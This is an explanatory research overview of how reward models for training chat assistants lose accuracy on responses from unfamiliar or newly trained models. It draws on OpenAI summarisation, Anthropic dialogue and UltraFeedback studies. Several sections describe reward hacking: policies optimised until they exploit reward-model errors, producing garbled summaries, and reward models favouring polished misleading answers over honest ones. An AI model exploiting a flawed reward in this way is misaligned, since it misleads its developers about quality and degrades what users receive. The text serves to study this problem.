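# Reward Model Accuracy on Responses from Models Not Seen in Training

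## What a reward model is, and what changes when a new model writes the responses

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score instead of text. Higher scores are meant to indicate responses that people would like better. Developers use the scores to train chat assistants and to choose among candidate answers. The best-known early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by labellers, then collected rankings of model outputs and used them to fine-tune it further with reinforcement learning. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

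Each response in a preference dataset usually comes from a language model, called its generator. A reward model learns from these responses and then scores responses from other generators, especially the policy, which is the model that developers are training with those scores. A generator is unseen if the training data contains none of its responses. Measuring a reward model's accuracy on an unseen generator's responses is difficult because someone must first create correct labels for them.

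### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

The training data consists of triples: a prompt x, a response y⁺ that a judge marked as better, and a response y⁻ that the judge marked as worse. One example is UltraFeedback, a public dataset used to train many reward models. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts, drew four models at random from a pool of 17 for each prompt, and had GPT-4 score the four answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A widely used version keeps one pair per prompt. The answer with the highest overall score becomes y⁺, and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes y⁻ (*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, 2025).

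The reward model starts out as an ordinary language model. Its developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs one number, so that r(x, y) = w · h(x, y), where h is the vector of internal activations for the prompt and response and w is a vector of learned weights. To turn two scores into a prediction about a pair, they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to estimate the strength of sports teams from the results of their matches:

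P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when y⁺ leads by one point and 1.31 when y⁻ leads by one point. The gradient shrinks as y⁺'s lead grows, so the pairs the model gets wrong move its weights the most.

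This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in each pair, so adding ten points to every score would not change it, and a single score has no meaning by itself. The loss includes only training pairs, so it does not directly constrain the score of an unfamiliar kind of response. That score depends on the features the model learned because they separated y⁺ from y⁻ in training. If most of the good answers come from one generator with a recognisable style, a model that scores style fits the data about as well as one that scores content.

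Cui and colleagues included several sizes of the same model series in their pool so that one style of text would appear in both good and bad answers. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studies how narrow training data can corrupt a reward model more broadly. Its 799 test pairs come from a separate generator, Claude Opus 4.8, in case the reward models had learned one generator's style.

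### How developers use the score

In reinforcement learning the policy π writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to raise the expected score, less a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

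In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights stay the same, but selection changes the distribution of responses by an amount that depends only on N. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula KL = log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0.64 for N = 4 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

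Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs, without a reward score in its loss:

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻, each measured against the starting model. When the pairs need labels, a reward model can supply them. In online DPO, the current policy writes two new responses to each prompt, the reward model picks which one is y⁺, and the policy trains on the pair. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses this method throughout. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* uses PairRM, an existing reward model, to label responses to UltraFeedback's prompts.

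These uses rely on different information from the scores. DPO uses only the order of the two responses in a pair, and best-of-N uses only which response scores highest. Reinforcement learning uses the score values themselves, so a few greatly overrated responses can do a lot of damage even when the reward model orders most pairs correctly.

### Pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau

Testing a reward model requires gold labels, which are judgements that the tester treats as correct. Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the gold-preferred response higher. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives half credit for ties, so a model that gives every response the same score gets 50%, the same as random guessing would get on average.

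When the gold labels rank more than two responses to a prompt, Kendall's tau compares the reward model's full ranking with the gold ranking. It counts the pairs of responses that both rankings put in the same order (concordant, C) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (discordant, D). Without ties, tau = (C − D) / (C + D), which ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one.

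Suppose four responses to one prompt have the gold order A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and a reward model scores them 0.8, 1.5, −0.2 and 0.3. The reward model's order is then B, A, D, C. Four responses make six pairs:

| Pair, gold-preferred response first | Score difference | Bradley–Terry probability for the gold-preferred response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.7 | 0.33 | discordant |
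| A, C | 1.0 | 0.73 | concordant |
| A, D | 0.5 | 0.62 | concordant |
| B, C | 1.7 | 0.85 | concordant |
| B, D | 1.2 | 0.77 | concordant |
| C, D | −0.5 | 0.38 | discordant |

Four pairs are concordant and two discordant, so tau = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33 and pairwise accuracy is 4/6, or 67%. Here, each measure can be calculated from the other. If a is the share of concordant pairs, the share of discordant pairs is 1 − a, so tau = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1, and a = (1 + tau)/2. A tau of 0.5 therefore corresponds to 75% accuracy, and a tau of 0.6 to 80%.

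The conversion holds only if accuracy covers all the pairs that tau covers, and many datasets keep just one pair per prompt. A second reward model that ranks the responses A, C, D, B also has two discordant pairs (B with C, and B with D), so its tau is 0.33 as well. If the test set pairs the best response with a random one of the others, as in UltraFeedback, the second model gets every pair right, for an accuracy of 100%. The first model gets the pair of A and B wrong, so its accuracy averages 67%. The two models also differ in best-of-4 selection, where the second picks A and the first picks B. Reported accuracy therefore depends on how the tester chose the pairs as well as on the reward model.

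Gold labels can come from human judges, from an answer key where the task has one, or from a stronger judge model. Gao and colleagues used a cheaper substitute for human judges, a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. The gold model could then score anything the policy wrote later. As a policy trained against one of the smaller models, its gold score rose at first and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes this pattern as its closest empirical antecedent. But a gold reward model also learns from training data, so it may be less reliable on responses unlike that data. Raychev and colleagues built a gold reward model for creative writing, and they caution that its 79% agreement with readers' votes on human-written stories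 does not establish that its preferences are reliable on stories from a trained policy.

### Why the generator at use time is almost always unseen

Preference datasets go out of date quickly as new models are released. *UltraFeedback* (Cui and colleagues) collected responses from a fair cross-section of the models available in 2023, including GPT-4, Bard, LLaMA2-Chat, Vicuna, Alpaca, Falcon and Pythia. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses 30 models from 12 families, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. These include Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek V3, none of which existed when *UltraFeedback* appeared. Anyone who trains a current model with a reward model built on the older dataset is therefore scoring responses from an unseen model from the first training step.

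Even a generator from the pool changes during reinforcement learning, because every update produces a slightly different model. Cui and colleagues used their reward model to improve UltraLM, which has two versions in the pool, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the starting policy grows steadily during reinforcement learning, roughly with the square of the number of steps when there is no penalty. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), recommends watching for this drift by tracking the distribution of scores and testing the trained policy with something other than the reward model that trained it.

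The makeup of the pairs also changes. Each UltraFeedback pair contains responses from two different models, sometimes GPT-4 and Alpaca, so the difference in quality can be obvious. In online DPO, both responses come from the same policy at the same point in training, so they will often be similar in style and quality. Judging which is better is therefore probably harder, whichever model generates them.

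An unseen generator can belong to a different model family, with different training data and different typical length, wording and formatting. It can also be a different size of a model in the pool, in which case its responses may be similar in style but different in quality. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters under the same reward model and found almost the same gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. This is some evidence that size alone matters little, but it comes from only two sizes of GPT-3.

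A policy changed by further training presents a different problem from a new model family, even though the policy is related to the model it started from. Training raises the probability of responses that score high, including those the reward model overrates, whereas there is no particular reason to expect a new family's responses to fall where the reward model errs. A reward model could therefore stay accurate on ten unfamiliar families and still lose accuracy on the policy it is used to train.

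An unseen generator does not always cause problems. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward on answers from four models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude-3-Haiku), froze it, and used it to train a policy, Qwen3-1.7B. On 25,600 of the policy's answers per run, the expected calibration error (the average gap between the reward's predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers) was 0.074, against 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. However, the policy was small and the questions had an answer key, which is an easier setting than open-ended chat.

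### Response shift and prompt shift

A reward model may have to score unfamiliar prompts as well as unfamiliar responses, and if both change at once, it is hard to tell which caused a drop in accuracy. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. Under prompt shift, the test prompts come from a different distribution than the training prompts, as when a reward model trained on discussion-forum posts has to judge summaries of news articles. Under response shift, the prompts come from the same distribution but the responses come from a different one, either because another model wrote them or because training has updated the policy. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines response shift by which models wrote the responses, and combines familiar and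 new prompts with responses from familiar and new models to get four test sets.

Researchers were already testing reward models under other kinds of shift in 2023. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested one reward model on English summaries with human preferences, then translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% on the English originals, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both. Translating the responses therefore reduced accuracy about three times as much as translating the prompts. It also raised the calibration error from 14.5% to 20.0%, so the reward model was more often confident and wrong.

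Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 shifts between training and test data, mostly changes in topic, difficulty or type of mistake. A LLaMA-30B reward model tuned on Python programming instructions reached 84% on questions about US history. The same approach often failed on more carefully constructed pairs, and even their better techniques stayed near chance or below it on 6 of the 15 hardest shifts. One of their categories, response quality, comes close to a change of generator. The reward model learns to tell bad answers from worse ones and is then tested on pairs of better answers.

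In both studies, the researchers could determine the labels in advance. LeVine and colleagues kept the human preferences for the English originals and assumed that translation did not change them. Clymer and colleagues got many of the inferior answers by asking ChatGPT to write worse ones. Responses from a new policy have no such labels, so someone has to judge them.

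## Fresh human labels on trained policies: summarisation at OpenAI and dialogue at Anthropic

The most direct way to test whether a reward model still works on a new policy is to ask people to judge that policy's responses. OpenAI did this for summaries in 2020, and Anthropic did it for dialogue in 2022. Their models had at most 52 billion parameters, and each company tested only its own series of models. Later researchers often replaced the people with a gold reward model or GPT-4, and they also tested responses from other model families. The two early studies remain useful because their gold labels came from the same kind of people whose preferences the reward model was meant to predict.

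### Optimising summaries until people dislike them

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) studied a narrow task, summarising a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They started with GPT-3-style models that they had fine-tuned to imitate the posters' own summaries. Paid labellers compared pairs of summaries, and the team trained a reward model on the comparisons. They then optimised a policy against the reward model using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, with the KL penalty included in the reward.

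An earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), collected labels and periodically retrained the reward model while the policy was training. Its labellers liked summaries that copied from the source, and they often disagreed with the researchers about quality. Stiennon and colleagues switched to large batches and worked more closely with their labellers. After each batch, they retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far. The reward model's training data therefore contained summaries from earlier policies, but none from the policy it would next be used to train.

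To find out how much a policy can be optimised against a reward model before its summaries get worse, OpenAI trained a range of policies against one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, for example, led to KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0, and the most heavily optimised policy reached about 250. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the Reddit users had written. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the reward model's scores into a prediction of how often people will prefer the policy's summary.

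With light optimisation, people liked the summaries better than before. With more, their preference fell behind the reward model's predictions, and eventually policies with higher scores produced summaries that people liked less. For example, the KL 250 policy summarised one post from a man who wanted to learn gymnastics and another from a tenant whose landlord had not repaired a fridge. Both summaries convey the rough gist of the post, but they also contain the phrase "stubbornly postponees", several question marks in a row, and a closing plea with swearing in it. The reward model's training data probably contained little or nothing in this style, so training would not have taught it to score such text low.

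The KL divergence at which this happens depends on the optimisation method, so 10 is not a general threshold. Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-N sampling against their reward models. At the same average reward, labellers judged the best-of-N and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, although the PPO policy had a higher KL divergence from the starting model.

### How often the reward model agreed with labellers

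Stiennon and colleagues separately measured how well reward models order two responses from the same policy, which average scores for whole policies do not show. In each pair, one model wrote both summaries with the same sampling settings, which removes differences in quality between generators. The figures below are agreement rates with single labellers, with standard errors.

| Model that wrote both summaries | Two labellers with each other | 6.7B reward model with a labeller | 1.3B reward model with a labeller |
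|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, imitation only | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 65.8% ± 2.0 |
| 6.7B, imitation only | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 67.5% ± 1.1 |
| 6.7B, after reinforcement learning | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 62.3% ± 2.1 | 57.4% ± 2.0 |

The team trained the policy in the last row against the 6.7B reward model, so the policy's summaries were not in that reward model's training data. Agreement was 7 to 9 points lower for this policy than for the two imitation models, even though the training data did include summaries from related policies. According to the paper's list of that data, about 12,000 of the roughly 65,000 comparisons included a summary from a 1.3B policy trained against the previous reward model.

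But the labellers also agreed with each other less often. The researchers themselves agreed only about 65% of the time when comparing two varied samples from one trained policy, against about 80% when comparing a sample from an imitation model with a human-written summary. Pairs from trained policies seem harder to tell apart, and that must explain some of the reward model's drop in accuracy.

A simple model of label noise gives a rough idea of how much. It assumes that one summary in each pair is really better and that each labeller independently picks it with probability p. Two labellers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If the reward model picks the better summary with probability q, it agrees with a labeller with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Solving these equations gives p = 0.81 and q = 0.84 for the first row, and p = 0.73 and q = 0.77 for the last. On this estimate, the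 6.7B reward model's accuracy fell from 84% to 77%, about as many points as its agreement with labellers did, but from a higher level. The estimate is very uncertain, because moving the labellers' agreement in the last row by one standard error in either direction gives values of q from 0.72 to 0.91.

Combining several labellers' votes reduces label noise, and Stiennon and colleagues did this for a few pairs. The 6.7B reward model agreed with the combined vote 72.5% of the time on the 1.3B imitation model's summaries and 75.0% on the trained policy's, so accuracy did not drop. But the second figure has a standard error of 9.8 points, which implies only about 20 pairs.

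Simpler measures of quality did worse on the trained policy. ROUGE, which counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, agreed with labellers 58% of the time on the 1.3B imitation model's pairs and 50% on the trained policy's. The probability that the 6.7B imitation model gave to a summary agreed with them 62% and 47% of the time, respectively. The reward model lost accuracy, but its scores still gave some information about what people preferred.

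### Two reward models from two halves of the data

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also looked for a check that needs no new human labels, which are slow and expensive to collect. Their data came from crowdworkers who chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between two responses at each turn. In some conversations the crowdworkers asked for help and picked the more helpful response, and in others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one.

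Bai and colleagues split the comparisons in half and trained two separate reward models, one on each half, called the train and test preference models. They optimised policies against the train model and scored the policies' responses with both models. To make the two sets of scores comparable, they subtracted each model's average score on a common set of held-out responses.

The two models agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples, then began to diverge, with the train model giving the policy's responses the higher average score. The team repeated this with policies and reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more robust.

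What the divergence measures becomes clear if each score is broken into parts. Let h be the score that people's preferences would justify, s an error that both reward models make, and e an error particular to one of them:

train score = h + s + e₁
test score = h + s + e₂

The difference is e₁ − e₂. Reinforcement learning raises the train score, so it favours responses for which e₁ is large, and e₂ is not expected to be large for the same responses. A growing gap shows that the policy is exploiting errors the train model learned from its own half of the data. The shared error s cancels out, so if the policy exploits s too, both scores rise together while people's opinion of the responses stays the same, and the gap understates the exploitation.

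The two reward models in this design are likely to share errors, because both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers and generators, and both models started from the same kind of pretrained model. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to check facts, and they noticed that the workers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work. A reward model trained on either half could learn to score such responses higher. On a separate test set, their reward model was confidently wrong about three pairs, and in each it scored a polished but misleading answer higher than an honest admission of ignorance. A second reward model trained on the other half might well make the same mistake. Bai and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive for this reason.

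### Comparing the scores with people's choices

Bai and colleagues therefore also had crowdworkers compare snapshots of a policy from different points in its training. The workers chatted with two snapshots at once and chose the better response at each turn. From these choices the team calculated Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Reward model scores can be converted to the same scale, with one point equal to about 174 Elo points. The reward model predicted much larger improvements during training than the crowdworkers' choices showed.

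Much of the reward model's apparent error came from prompt shift rather than response shift. During training, the policy added one response to a conversation that other models had written, whereas in the crowdworker tests the snapshots had written the earlier turns themselves. When Bai and colleagues applied the reward model to the actual crowdworker conversations, the predicted improvement came much closer to what people reported. They also checked whether the reward model's rankings were better than its score values by using only its choice of winner in each pair, but this made little difference.

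The same study contains some evidence on generator size. Almost all of the comparisons came from 52-billion-parameter models, but Anthropic also used the reward models to train policies more than fifty times smaller, and crowdworkers judged that these had improved. Training was less stable for the small policies, probably because their responses differed from those the reward models were trained on. The improvement fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that policy size made little difference, though the models in each study all belonged to one family.

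### New labels every week

Training pushed an earlier Anthropic policy's responses beyond the best ones in its data. In the conversations meant to provoke harm, crowdworkers had chosen the worse response each time, so the data contained few good answers to harmful requests. On such requests, the policy's scores reached the upper end of the range in the labelled data. The policy also recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user showed any displeasure.

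Even on helpfulness, Bai and colleagues found that reward models were less accurate at comparing better responses. Accuracy fell as they raised the minimum score that both responses in a pair had to exceed. They gave several reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores.

They responded by repeating the whole process about once a week for around five weeks. Each time, they trained the best policy they could, let crowdworkers talk to it, and added the new comparisons to the old ones. They then trained new reward models on the combined data and new policies against those reward models. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they gave the crowdworkers several snapshots at once. This produced 22,000 comparisons, all about helpfulness, in addition to 44,000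 from the original model and 52,000 from best-of-N sampling, usually with N = 16.

The final reward model, trained on all three sets, was right on 74% of held-out pairs from the original model, 70% of those from best-of-N sampling and 67% of those from the weekly policies. It did worst on the weekly policies even though its training data included comparisons from them. Low accuracy on a recent policy's responses therefore does not prove that the reward model has failed to generalise. Bai and colleagues concluded that the responses had become better and so harder to rank.

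Noise in the labels would also lower all three figures. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's published dialogue comparisons, each in a different random order, and averaged the score difference for each pair. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average score was higher for the response that the crowdworker had rejected, even though the models had trained on the crowdworker's label. They then had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. Its labels matched the crowdworkers' on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the average difference most strongly favoured the crowdworker's choice, on 54.4% where the difference was near zero, and on 16.4% of the 500 pairs where it most strongly favoured the rejected response. GPT-4 makes mistakes too, but the pattern suggests that many of the labels were wrong or nearly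 random, and no reward model can predict such labels reliably.

Bai and colleagues collected the weekly labels because they hoped to improve calibration at high scores. The three accuracy figures cannot confirm that calibration improved, and they do not show how accurate the reward model would have been on the newest policies without the new labels.

In a controlled comparison, Anthropic trained two policies with identical settings against different reward models. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons from the original model. The other learned from the same number, with about 15,000 each from the original model, best-of-N sampling and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model. Since the amount of data was the same, the kind of data must have mattered. But the second set added both best-of-N and weekly comparisons,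 so the benefit could have come from either or both.

### Does adding the policy's responses restore accuracy?

A direct test would train two reward models, one with labelled responses from the new policy and one without, and measure the accuracy of both on fresh pairs from that policy. The Anthropic comparison had two such reward models, but it compared the policies trained against them. A better policy suggests a better reward model, but only indirectly, because a policy can improve for other reasons.

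Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, tried to get the benefit of fresh human labels without collecting any. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policy with a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons. They note that PPO more than doubles the average length of responses in this setting, so the trained policy's text differs visibly from the reward model's training data. They then sampled ten responses per prompt from the policy and retrained the reward model on them. Finally, they trained a second policy from the same starting point as the first, using the retrained reward model.

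They used the samples in two ways. First, they trained the reward model to give similar internal representations to two responses that the policy wrote to the same prompt. This familiarises the model with the policy's text but provides no information about which response is better. Second, they created artificial preference pairs. A separate model grouped the ten responses to each prompt by meaning. If the largest group contained at least half of the responses, they used its highest-scoring response as the preferred response and a random response from outside the group as the rejected one. They discarded prompts where no group was that large. The idea is that an answer the policy gives often is more likely to be correct, which suits factual questions better than creative ones.

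The second method did better. On the 805 instructions of AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that uses prompted language models as simulated judges, the ordinary PPO policy beat the reference model text-davinci-003 46.8% of the time, the first method's policy 49.1% and the second's 50.2%. Human judges gave the same order with smaller differences, at 55.1%, 56.5% and 57.4%. The standard error of a win rate on 805 prompts is about 1.8 points, so the improvement is modest. Two other benchmarks, with 100 and 80 prompts, showed gains of 3 and 5 points, or three to four prompts each.

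Lang and colleagues also compared different ways to label the policy's responses. They measured how often the labels matched those of the simulated judges, then retrained the reward model on each set:

| Source of the labels for the policy's responses | Labels that match the simulated judges | Win rate of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | – | 46.8% |
| The policy judges pairs of its own responses | 52% | 46.0% |
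| The original reward model judges the pairs | 56% | 48.9% |
| Most common meaning preferred, all prompts | 55% | 48.7% |
| Most common meaning preferred, confident prompts only | 59% | 50.2% |

The 56% is the original reward model's pairwise accuracy on its own policy's responses, which is barely better than guessing. Lang and colleagues give no matching figure for responses from the starting model, so we can't tell how much accuracy the reward model lost during training. These pairs may have been hard from the beginning.

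The third row also makes it unclear why retraining helped. When the original reward model supplied the labels, they added no new information about which responses were better, and 44% of them disagreed with the judges. The win rate still rose by about two points, most of the gain that the best method achieved. So part of the improvement may have come from something other than a more accurate reward model. Length is one possibility, since the preferred responses in the artificial pairs averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449. Lang and colleagues do not report the retrained reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses, so their results do not show whether retraining restored it.

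Wang and colleagues also wanted to avoid new labels for each round of training. They used meta-learning, which trains a model so that what it learns in one setting carries over to another. Their reward model learns from the existing comparisons in a way that should also let it tell the new policy's responses apart, so they could repeat the process with each newly trained policy. On Anthropic's dialogue data and OpenAI's summarisation data, the language model improved consistently for three to four rounds. As with the other gains in this line of work, the policy could have improved because the reward model was more accurate or only because it could separate responses the old one scored alike.

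## One generator swapped: UltraFeedback reward models tested on Llama 3 responses

OpenAI and Anthropic tested their reward models only on responses from their own language models. In 2024, Lin and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from models available in 2023, and tested them on responses that two newer Llama 3 models wrote to UltraFeedback prompts. This was an early controlled test of response shift, and later researchers extended it to more generators. Lin and colleagues mainly wanted to compare two kinds of reward model, and this affected which numbers they reported.

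### Explicit and implicit reward models

An explicit reward model is the kind described so far, a language model with a final layer that outputs one number. An implicit reward model has no such layer. It consists of a policy π that developers have trained with DPO and the reference model π₀ that the policy started from. Its score for a response is

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where β is the constant from the DPO loss, which Lin and colleagues set to 0.03. A response gets a high score if DPO training made it more probable.

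The formula comes from the KL-penalised objective that reinforcement learning maximises. The policy that maximises it exactly is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. Putting the difference between the two rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss. DPO therefore trains a policy and a reward model at the same time.

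Suppose each word is one token and DPO has made each word of a 200-word response 5% more probable. The log ratio is 200 × log 1.05 = 9.8, and multiplying by 0.03 gives a score of 0.29. If DPO has made each word of another 200-word response 5% less probable, that response scores −0.31. The difference of 0.60 corresponds to a predicted probability of 65% that the first response is better. Since the log ratio is a sum over words, a 400-word response with the same 5% gain per word would score twice as high as the first.

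In theory, the two kinds of reward model should agree with enough data and training. In practice, the implicit model's score depends on how well a language model predicts every word of a response, while the explicit model only has to learn which responses are better. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, conjecture that a model that judges text usually generalises better than one that writes it, and suggest that this is why policies improve when a reward model labels new pairs for them.

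### Training on one dataset and testing on five others

Lin and colleagues trained an explicit and an implicit reward model from each of three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each reward model on UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public website that shows two models' answers side by side) or HH-RLHF (Anthropic's published dialogue comparisons). They then tested it on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from five others. The table shows the accuracy of the Gemma-2B models trained on UltraFeedback. For comparison, the last column shows the accuracy of explicit Gemma-2B models trained on the same dataset as the test, where there was one.

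| Test set | Labels from | Explicit, trained on UltraFeedback | Implicit, trained on UltraFeedback | Explicit, trained on the test set's own dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 77.7% | 74.2% | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | people | 74.4% | 71.1% | 74.1% |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 69.7% | 65.4% | – |
| Summarisation | people | 62.5% | 60.6% | – |
| WebGPT | people | 62.2% | 57.3% | – |
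| HH-RLHF | people | 58.0% | 56.8% | 70.4% |

The third column mixes the effect of new generators on reward models with other differences between the datasets. Anthropic's crowdworkers both wrote the prompts for HH-RLHF and labelled the responses. WebGPT's questions come from a Reddit forum, and some of its answers come from models that could browse the web. Nectar is closer to UltraFeedback, which supplied some of its prompts, and GPT-4 labelled both. Yet accuracy was lower on Nectar than on Chatbot Arena, which people labelled.

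The test sets also differ in how predictable their labels are, as the last column shows. On Chatbot Arena, the model trained on UltraFeedback got 74.4%, and an explicit model trained on Chatbot Arena got 74.1%, so training on a different dataset did not reduce accuracy. The drop from 77.7% on UltraFeedback probably means that users' votes are harder to predict than GPT-4's choices. On HH-RLHF, the model trained on UltraFeedback was 19.7 points below its 77.7%. A model trained on HH-RLHF was also 7.3 points below 77.7%, which leaves 12.4 points for the change of dataset. This split is rough because the datasets differ in size. The UltraFeedback models trained on about 100,000 comparisons, but Chatbot Arena has only about 22,000, so the Arena model might have done better with more data.

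The remaining 12.4 points do not isolate the effect of the generator either. In part of HH-RLHF, crowdworkers compared responses by how harmful they were, but Cui and colleagues deliberately added no safety conversations to UltraFeedback. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback therefore had few examples that could teach it to prefer less harmful responses, whichever model wrote them.

The comparison between explicit and implicit reward models is more reliable, because both judged the same pairs with the same labels. Averaged over the three base models and three training datasets, their accuracy was within 0.1 points on held-out pairs from their own training data, but the explicit models were 2.8 points more accurate on the other datasets. Lin and colleagues found that the explicit model won 52.4% of the time on its own dataset and 95.2% of the time on the others.

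The implicit Gemma-2B model trained on Chatbot Arena was an exception, scoring about a point higher than the explicit one on both UltraFeedback and Nectar. It also averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, a published collection of labelled pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, against 56.3% for the explicit model. When the training data was UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, the explicit model scored 6 to 7 points higher on RewardBench.

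### Keeping the prompts and replacing the responses

To study response shift alone, Lin and colleagues had two Llama 3 models write new responses to UltraFeedback's validation prompts. GPT-4 then judged which response in each pair was better, following the procedure that produced the original labels. The researchers tested explicit and implicit reward models that they had trained from Gemma-2B on the original UltraFeedback data. Because the prompts and labels came from the same sources as in training, this design comes closest, of the designs covered so far, to changing only the generator.

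One of the two new generators was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model. The other was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Dong and colleagues had trained with iterative DPO, a form of online DPO that runs in rounds. Dong and colleagues started from their own fine-tuned version of Meta's base model, not from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The two generators share only that base model, so a difference between them could come from the fine-tuning data as well as from the preference training. Lin and colleagues label the two sets of responses SFT (supervised fine-tuning) and RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which misleadingly suggests the same model before and after preference training.

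Dong and colleagues had also trained their policy against a different reward model, which they built from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a mixture of public preference datasets. The policy was therefore not trained against the Gemma-2B reward models that Lin and colleagues tested, although it could have learned to exploit some of the same errors because Dong and colleagues used UltraFeedback in their data mixtures. Judging this policy's responses is probably easier for a reward model than judging responses from a policy trained against that reward model.

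Lin and colleagues published the accuracies on these responses only as a bar chart, with no values printed on the bars and an axis that runs from 50% to 80%, so numbers read off it are accurate to about a point at best. They report that the implicit reward model did consistently worse than the explicit one. The chart has only one pair of bars for the new responses, so it does not show whether the reward models did worse on the policy trained with iterative DPO than on Meta's model. Their numerical comparison covers all the shifts they studied, across which the implicit model was on average 3 points less accurate than the explicit one and at most 7 points less accurate.

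A parallel test of prompt shift used summaries of Reddit posts for training and summaries of news articles for testing, with the same group of labellers. The explicit model did better here too. The chart is not a good basis for comparing how much new prompts and new responses hurt accuracy, because the two tests used different training data and tasks.

Even with exact values, a drop in accuracy from the old responses to the new ones would be hard to interpret. The new datasets' names suggest that a single model wrote both responses in each pair, and such pairs are usually closer in quality than UltraFeedback's mixed ones. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other less often on pairs from a trained policy, and something similar could happen here. Accuracy could then fall because the pairs are harder to judge, even if the reward model handles Llama 3's style well.

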